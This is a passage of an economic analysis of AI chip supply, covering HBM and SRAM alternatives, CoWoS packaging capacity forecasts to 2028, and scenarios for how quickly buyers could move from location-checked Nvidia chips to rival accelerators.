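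But a logic die designed for TSMC's process won't work on Samsung's. The designer has to lay out the circuits again, test them and learn to manufacture the chip with good yields, which usually takes years. Google seems to be considering a more limited step. According to Rambler, citing The Information, it is discussing using Samsung's 2-nanometre process for the die that links a future TPU to its memory, while TSMC makes the main computing die. Mass production could start in 2028, but Google may change its plans.

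### Other packaging still needs HBM

Intel has approved HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron for its nine-reticle EMIB-T packages, according to 快科技's *英特尔EMIB-T封装明年量产 三大厂商HBM验证完成* (2026). The same three companies supply the memory for chips packaged at TSMC. A rival using EMIB-T can therefore choose any of the three, but it has to compete with Nvidia for the memory.

If each of Google's 3 million TPUs had as much memory as a Rubin, they would need 24 million 36-gigabyte HBM stacks, enough for 2 million MI455Xs. Google may have reserved its memory long ago, but HBM is nearly sold out, so a smaller designer that found packaging at Intel might still be unable to get memory.

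### Accelerators that keep their memory on the chip

A designer can avoid HBM by storing data in SRAM, memory built into the logic die itself. SRAM is very fast because the data travels only a short distance. But each bit usually takes six transistors, compared with one transistor and one capacitor in DRAM, so a logic die has room for very little SRAM.

Speed matters most when a model writes an answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. In a conventional model, the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, each time it produces the next token. For one user, this sets an upper limit:

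tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes. Rubin reads 19.2 terabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 274 tokens a second for one user. It can produce far more in total with more users, because it can apply each weight it reads to several conversations at once.

Cerebras makes a processor from almost an entire wafer, and it needs neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging. The processor, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and an advertised memory bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second, about a thousand times that of Nvidia's Rubin. Other limits keep its actual speed well below what this bandwidth alone would allow, but it can still serve a single user much faster than most GPUs.

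However, Cerebras needs a great deal of TSMC's silicon. It makes one processor from a wafer that has room for roughly 60 dies of the maximum size, enough for 15 to 25 two-die accelerators after normal losses. Its WSE-3 processor uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so it doesn't compete directly for the 3-nanometre wafers that Google and Amazon want. Cerebras has also promised much of its output to OpenAI, announcing in January 2026 that it would supply 750 megawatts of computing capacity by 2028.

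Groq, another American company, took the opposite approach and linked hundreds of small chips. Its first chip had 230 megabytes of SRAM and was made by GlobalFoundries, so it avoided TSMC altogether. But in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. A buyer who wants this kind of chip may now end up buying from Nvidia.

### Why most of these chips are for running models

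Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. A model that needs 70 gigabytes to run, at one byte per weight, therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes to train, not counting intermediate results.

| Processor | Memory per processor | Processors needed to run the model | Processors needed to train it |
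|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB of HBM | 1 | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | 2 | 26 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 305 | 4,870 |

These are the minimum numbers of processors needed to hold the data. Developers use far more to finish training in a reasonable time. Running a model also takes extra memory for each conversation, so very long documents are hard to process on chips with little SRAM.

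SRAM's speed also helps less in training. A training system processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it once, so arithmetic capacity usually limits it before memory bandwidth does. Cerebras takes advantage of this by keeping the weights in separate, slower memory and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. This lets its systems train large models, but a buyer would have to adapt software written for GPUs.

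Google is reportedly working on a more specialised chip, Frozen V2, to run its Gemini models. Zafar (2026) reports in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* that Morgan Stanley expects the chip to use on-chip SRAM and avoid TSMC's CoWoS packaging, with limited production in 2027 and larger volumes in 2028. Zafar compares it to chips from the start-up Taalas, which build a model's weights permanently into the circuits. Chips with permanent weights can't train a model, because training changes the weights, and each major new model needs a new chip. If Frozen V2 keeps its weights in ordinary SRAM, Google could update them.

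Either way, a neocloud would have little use for a chip tailored to Gemini, but it might benefit indirectly if Google moved some of its own work to Frozen V2 and sold more of its ordinary TPUs.

### Accelerators with cheaper memory

Some accelerators replace HBM with the kinds of DRAM found in phones and graphics cards. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, a card that runs AI models using 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the type used in phones. Intel announced Crescent Island, with 160 gigabytes of a similar type, the same month. HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as LPDDR, so the memory in one AI200 uses roughly as much wafer capacity as 256 gigabytes of HBM.

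These chips can hold large models but read them slowly. If a chip reads one terabyte a second, for example, it can generate at most 14 tokens a second for one user with the 70-gigabyte model. That may be enough for sorting documents overnight, or for other work that lets the chip process many requests together. The memory would be too slow for a programmer waiting for an answer, and much too slow for training a large model across thousands of chips.

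Ordinary DRAM is scarce too, and mostly comes from the same three companies. But a buyer who only needs to run models could combine these cards with a smaller number of HBM accelerators reserved for urgent work.

### Huawei

Huawei's Ascend accelerators come from a largely separate supply chain. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes the logic dies without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. The United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. Huawei announced in 2025 that its next chips would use HBM of its own design, so its output depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can mass-produce that memory.

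More of Huawei's Ascend chips would add to the world's supply without taking much packaging or memory from AMD or Google. But Huawei's output was small in 2025. A US official told Congress that June that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips will want most of it.

Huawei's possible foreign customers also differ from AMD's. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules. A European neocloud with American clients or lenders probably wouldn't take that risk just to avoid a location check. A Southeast Asian firm that Nvidia no longer supplies has less to lose, especially if most of its clients are Chinese.

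## How much substitution is possible after six months, two years and four years?

If buyers who account for 30% of Nvidia's demand turned away from governed chips on 1 January 2027, rivals could probably make about 12% of the extra chips those buyers would want by the middle of 2027. That share would rise to about two-thirds by the end of 2028 and nearly all by the end of 2030. These are the scenario's middle results, and their ranges are wide, with the widest for 2028.

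### Measuring the response

Supply elasticity measures how strongly producers respond to price:

supply elasticity = % change in quantity supplied ÷ % change in price

If packaging prices rise by 20% and suppliers offer 5% more packaging as a result, the supply elasticity is 0.25.

Substitution elasticity, σ, measures how buyers divide their orders:

σ = % change in (rival chips ÷ Nvidia chips) ÷ % change in (Nvidia price ÷ rival price)

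Governance features can fit into this formula as if they were a price rise. Suppose a buyer would pay $33,000 for an ordinary chip but only $30,000 for the same chip with location checks. The buyer treats a governed chip priced at $30,000 as though it cost $33,000, so the burden, g, is 10%. If neither Nvidia nor its rivals change their prices, the ratio that buyers want becomes:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + g)^σ

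If σ is 2, g is 10% and rivals start with 45 chips for every 55 of Nvidia's, then the ratio of rivals' chips to Nvidia's rises by 21%, and the rivals' share goes from 45% to about 50%.

The checks themselves cost little, so most of g comes from distrust, which varies widely between buyers. It may be zero for an American cloud company whose chips are exempt, and so high for a foreign defence ministry that no discount would persuade it to buy.

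### Why buyers respond more over time

The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1947 that buyers respond to a lasting price change at least as strongly in the long run as in the short run, a result he called the Le Chatelier principle.

C_S(p) is the least an AI developer can pay for a fixed amount of computing when governed chips have an effective price of p and the developer can't change its software or data centres. C_L(p) is the least it can pay when it can change them. At the original price the two costs are equal, because the developer had already arranged its software and data centres to suit that price. At any other price C_L can't be higher than C_S, since the developer could leave them as they were.

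The C_L curve therefore touches the C_S curve at the original price and lies on or below it everywhere else, so it must bend downwards at least as sharply there. The slope of each curve equals the number of governed chips the developer buys, so as the effective price rises from its original level, that number must initially fall at least as fast along C_L as along C_S.

The result applies to small price changes that last. A developer that expected the Chip Security Act to impose similar duties on rivals' exported chips within a year would be unwise to spend 2027 rewriting its software for AMD. The two-year and four-year results below assume that Nvidia's chips remain the only governed chips or carry a much stricter condition than rivals' chips.

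### What a capacity limit does to the measurement

Rivals sell as many chips as buyers want or as many as they can make, whichever is less. Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2 and the burden is 30%. Out of every 100 accelerators, buyers would want 58 from rivals, up from 45. If rivals can make only 47, the ratio of their chips to Nvidia's rises by about 8%. An economist who compared that increase with the 30% burden would estimate σ at about 0.3 instead of 2.

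Where supply limits substitution, rivals' prices would rise instead. An increase of about 25% could reduce demand for their chips from 58 to 47, but it would also cancel most of what buyers would gain by avoiding a 30% burden. AMD's largest customers have long-term agreements, so new customers would pay most of the increase.

### CoWoS capacity from 2023 to 2028

TSMC had capacity for 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, according to the figures Epoch AI uses. That capacity has since grown about ninefold.

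| End of year | Wafers a month at TSMC | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce |
| 2026 | 130,000–140,000 | Taiwanese analysts and Mizuho |
| 2027 | 180,000–227,000 | UBS (lowest) and TrendForce (highest) |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese analysts |

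Forecasts of CoWoS output for 2027 conflict. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relayed market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month. UBS expects 180,000 at TSMC by the end of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*. Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000, from industry estimates cited by TrendForce.

The 227,000 is more likely a target for the end of 2027 than an average for the year. If capacity grew steadily from 130,000 at the start of 2027, an average of 227,000 would require 324,000 by December, far above any other forecast. As a year-end target, 227,000 would mean growth of about 75% over 2027. Tom's Hardware compares it with a 2026 figure of 106,000, which is probably an average for that year, so capacity appears to more than double in a year.

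DIGITIMES forecasts demand for 2.165 million TSMC wafers in 2027. If TSMC's monthly rate grows steadily from 130,000 wafers, UBS's year-end figure would give 1.86 million over the year, 14% below demand. A year-end rate of 200,000 a month would leave TSMC about 9% short, and 227,000 would nearly meet demand. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal* reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow from about 20% in 2026 to about 10% in 2027. A year-end rate of 200,000 fits that forecast best, and the scenario below uses it.

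UBS is more optimistic than DIGITIMES about companies other than TSMC. It raised its forecast for worldwide capacity at the end of 2027 from 260,000 to 270,000 wafers a month. That includes 70,000 at ASE, where DIGITIMES expects 45,000. On UBS's figures, TSMC would have two-thirds of the world's capacity by then.

聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* reports that analysts estimate packaging capacity at the end of 2028 will be 260,000 wafers at TSMC and the equivalent of 110,000 at ASE, Amkor and others.

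Chip output will probably grow more slowly than wafer capacity because packages are getting larger. TrendForce expected Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to rise by about 30% in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. Even the lower estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers for that year, 595,000, is 58% above Epoch AI's estimate of its 2025 use.

### What sets the pace of new capacity

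If TSMC ordered a new production line in response to a departure from Nvidia in January 2027, the line could not add output within six months because its tools would not arrive in time. Delivery times for chipmaking equipment have reached eight months, and Chen put them at seven to nine months or more for packaging tools. A tool ordered in January might therefore arrive between August and October. If installation and trial runs take another two or three months, it would add little output before the end of the year.

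By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as many tools as it had originally estimated, according to Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives. Tom's Hardware also reported that TSMC had accepted existing prices for that year's equipment orders, although it usually bargains for discounts or extra features. An Nvidia rival that paid ASE to build a new line would have to compete for tools with TSMC, which cares more about speed than price.

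Buildings take longer. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it had nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide and would build 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years (transcript in 华尔街见闻, *台积电法说会*, 2026). These totals include both chip factories and packaging plants, so they don't show how much CoWoS capacity TSMC will add. TSMC expects to spend significantly more on capital investment from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It has sent staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres before committing the money.

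TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid. Analysts who forecast 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 expect much of the growth to come from two packaging plants in Arizona and one in Taiwan. But The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, citing The Register, reported that TSMC's Arizona packaging plants would not open until 2029 and that Amkor's would open in 2028. If those dates are right, TSMC would need to add more packaging capacity in Taiwan to reach 260,000 on time.

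A deal with the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries is another indication of how long expansion takes. In October 2026 it agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC in Malta, New York, under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. The Malta factory already exists, yet CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* reported that volume production would not begin to ramp up until the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. GlobalFoundries hasn't said how many interposers it will supply. The deal also eases only one step of packaging, because TSMC or a partner will still have to attach the dies and memory.

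TSMC is also developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Large packages waste much of a round wafer, and panels reduce that waste because they lose less space at the edges. UBS expects CoPoS to start volume production in 2028 or 2029, so it might affect packaging supply by the end of the four-year period.

Memory factories follow a similar timetable. In November 2025 Samsung said that its fifth production line in Pyeongtaek would start operating in 2028, and in December Micron said that its first new factory in Idaho would start producing wafers in mid-2027. The manufacturers must then turn these wafers into finished HBM and get customers to approve it. Much of the output in 2028 and 2029 also already has a buyer. A rival would therefore gain little from more packaging lines before 2029 unless it had also reserved memory.

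Nvidia also plans to increase the substrate capacity for its products 2.5 times over three years and to double its testing capacity between 2026 and 2027. It has added Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a South Korean manufacturer, as a substrate supplier with capacity available immediately. By 2028, Nvidia's orders should take up a significant part of that company's annual output.

### Why the CoWoS price rise doesn't give an elasticity

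TSMC plans to raise CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%, according to a report in Taiwan's China Times that Asianet Newsable relayed. TSMC hasn't confirmed the plan. The same report includes a forecast that capacity will grow 54%, from 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 200,000 in 2027. These figures don't give a meaningful estimate of supply elasticity. Dividing 54% by 20% gives 2.7, while using the 10% price rise and the 227,000 target gives 7.5.

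The capacity plans came before the price rise. The figure of 200,000 was already circulating in July 2026, three months before the price report, and TSMC must order tools well before it opens the 2027 lines. If TSMC had left its prices unchanged, dividing the same growth by a price change of zero would have given an infinite elasticity.

TSMC also doesn't raise CoWoS prices far enough to balance supply and demand, so it allocates capacity among customers who would buy more at the current price. In July, C.C. Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). When a supplier rations its output, price changes are a poor guide to what would make it build more.

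A wafer of large Rubin packages also takes more work and much more testing than a wafer of older chips, so part of the increase may pay for that extra work.

The available reports don't show how much more packaging capacity TSMC would build if its packaging price were 10% higher and everything else stayed the same, so they can't be used to measure the elasticity of supply. Price may matter little, because packaging is a small part of an accelerator's cost. Packaging a Rubin-class chip costs $900 to $1,000, so a 20% increase adds at most $200. AMD could easily pay that and still have to wait for a slot.

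Customers' commitments probably influence TSMC's decisions to add packaging lines more than price does, so buyers who leave Nvidia may not prompt it to build any. If a neocloud moves an order from Nvidia to AMD, AMD needs more packaging and Nvidia needs less, which leaves total demand almost unchanged. TSMC has a clear reason to expand only if Nvidia's waiting customers take the chips from the cancelled order, or if AMD's chips need more packaging than the Nvidia chips they replace.

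### One scenario at three dates

The scenario covers CoWoS lines at TSMC and starts from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Capacity grows to 165,000 by mid-2027, 260,000 by the end of 2028 and 360,000 by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure assumes that TSMC adds capacity for 50,000 wafers a month each year after 2028. If no buyers leave Nvidia, its share of capacity falls from 60% at the start to 55% in mid-2027 and 50% at the two later dates. All other CoWoS customers count as rivals, so the rivals' figures include some server processors.

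In all three cases, Nvidia immediately and permanently loses 30% of its demand. That would be a very strong reaction to location checks. If Nvidia and its rivals began with equal shares, it would imply a burden of 36% when σ is 2, or 13% when σ is 5.

The cases differ in three assumptions. The figures in each cell apply to mid-2027, the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
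|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for Nvidia chips ÷ Nvidia's supply, before anyone leaves | 1.25 / 1.18 / 1.10 | 1.18 / 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.06 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Share of released packaging that rivals can use | 15% / 60% / 80% | 25% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 90% / 95% |
| Share of remaining unmet demand that new lines serve | 0 / 0 / 25% | 0 / 25% / 50% | 0 / 50% / 100% |

In the first row, Nvidia's waiting list shortens as manufacturers expand. The middle value for mid-2027 is the gap implied by Nvidia's August 2026 forecast, and the high case assumes that a tenth of the demand in that forecast was duplicate orders. The conversion rates for mid-2027 come from the earlier estimates of production times. Later rates are higher because rivals will have had time to redesign packages and sign contracts.

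TrendForce gives some support for that increase. It expects Amazon and Microsoft to join Nvidia and AMD in using CoWoS-L, starting in 2027. That would make more of Nvidia's packaging slots suitable for rivals' chips.

In the middle case, at the end of 2028, Nvidia has packaging lines for 130,000 wafers a month and demand for 143,000, of which 43,000 comes from the departing buyers. Once they leave, Nvidia needs only 100,000, which frees capacity for about 30,000. Rivals can use 80% of that, or 24,000. New lines cover a quarter of the departing buyers' other 19,000, or about 5,000, so the departure gives rivals roughly 29,000 wafers a month, two-thirds of the packaging those buyers need.

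| Thousands of wafers a month | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' growth since 2026 that would have happened anyway | 22 | 78 | 128 |
| Extra from released capacity (low / middle / high) | 2 / 4 / 9 | 14 / 24 / 35 | 33 / 49 / 51 |
| Extra from new lines built because buyers left | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 3 |
| Total extra as a share of what departing buyers want | 5% / 12% / 32% | 30% / 67% / 95% | 67% / 95% / 100% |

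The rivals' planned growth is much larger than either effect of the departure, so a large rise in their packaging would not by itself show that buyers had left governed chips. If their packaging rose from 52,000 wafers a month to 159,000 by the end of 2028, less than a third of that growth would be related to the departure in the middle case.

New lines contribute most in the low case for 2030, because Nvidia's waiting customers take much of the capacity that departing buyers give up, and rivals have to build what they can't take over. Where Nvidia releases plenty of capacity, rivals have little reason to build more in response to the departure.

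In the middle case for mid-2027, Nvidia gives up about 16,000 wafers a month, but rivals can use only 4,000 of them. TSMC would probably let Nvidia keep using the other 12,000 until a rival had dies ready, rather than leave the capacity idle.

The extra 4,000 wafers would still produce about 35,000 of AMD's MI455Xs a month, at nine packages per wafer and a 97% yield. That would supply three or four neoclouds that each wanted 10,000. The 29,000 wafers at the end of 2028 would produce about 250,000 a month.

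Departing buyers could get more chips than these figures suggest by trading places with AMD's other customers. Rivals plan to use about 74,000 wafers a month in mid-2027. If the customers waiting for a tenth of those chips were willing to take governed Nvidia chips instead, departing buyers could immediately have the output of over 7,000 wafers a month, almost twice what released capacity would provide. But rivals' existing customers are also waiting for chips, and might claim the extra ones before anyone leaving Nvidia could get them.

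### Which assumption matters most

Substitution depends most on the share of buyers who want to leave. In the middle case for the end of 2028, rivals gain about 4,000 wafers a month if 10% of Nvidia's demand leaves, 29,000 if 30% leaves, and 53,000 if 50% leaves. Supply limits protect Nvidia best against a small departure because waiting customers take nearly all the cancelled chips.

| Assumption changed, end of 2028 | Range tested | Rivals' extra wafers a month |
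|---|---|---|
| Share of Nvidia's demand that leaves | 10% to 50% | 4,000 to 53,000 |
| Demand for Nvidia chips ÷ supply | 1.47 to 1.00 | 14,000 to 33,000 |
| Unmet demand that new lines serve | 0 to 50% | 24,000 to 33,000 |
| Released capacity that rivals can use | 60% to 90% | 24,000 to 31,000 |
| TSMC's total capacity | 230,000 to 260,000 | 25,000 to 29,000 |

The length of Nvidia's waiting list matters most among the supply assumptions. At a ratio of 1.47, the longest list considered earlier, Nvidia would release no capacity and rivals would depend entirely on new lines. An Arizona delay that cut TSMC's total to 230,000 would change the effect of the departure much less, although it would also slow rivals' planned growth.

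Memory could affect the 2028 result more than these individual supply changes. The middle case assumes that rivals can buy the HBM that Nvidia no longer needs. If long-term contracts prevented that, leaving rivals with enough memory for only 40% of the released packaging and none for new lines, they would gain 12,000 wafers a month instead of 29,000.

### Whether the delay helps a rule on Nvidia alone

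If a government could at first persuade only Nvidia to adopt location checks, supply limits would keep most buyers who objected from switching for at least a year. The government could use that year to extend the rule to AMD, Google and Amazon. TSMC and its rivals would also hesitate to build production lines for customers whose reason for switching might soon disappear.

Nvidia would probably help to extend the rule equally to every designer, because that would remove its disadvantage. In the middle case, it gives up 23% of its packaging by the end of 2028, so it would lose heavily if its chips remained the only ones governed.

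One reason not to rely on supply limits is that Google and Anthropic already use TPUs or Trainium on a large scale, so they don't have to find new suppliers to avoid a rule on Nvidia. Even if no buyer left Nvidia, half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity could serve other designers by the end of 2028, though some of it would go to server processors. A regulator trying to locate the world's AI computing power through a rule on Nvidia alone would therefore miss a large part of it from the first day.

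Small numbers of chips can also matter a great deal if the rule is meant to stop a few buyers from moving accelerators to China. Those buyers might need tens of thousands of chips, which rivals could supply within months by redirecting existing orders, even if a general move away from Nvidia were impossible.

The delay's usefulness therefore depends on the rule's purpose. It gives reasonable protection against ordinary customers leaving en masse during the first year, and somewhat less by the end of the second. It gives very little against a determined buyer who needs a few racks. For export enforcement, it matters more whether AMD's and Google's exported chips face the same checks, and the Chip Security Act would settle that sooner than TSMC could build new packaging lines.
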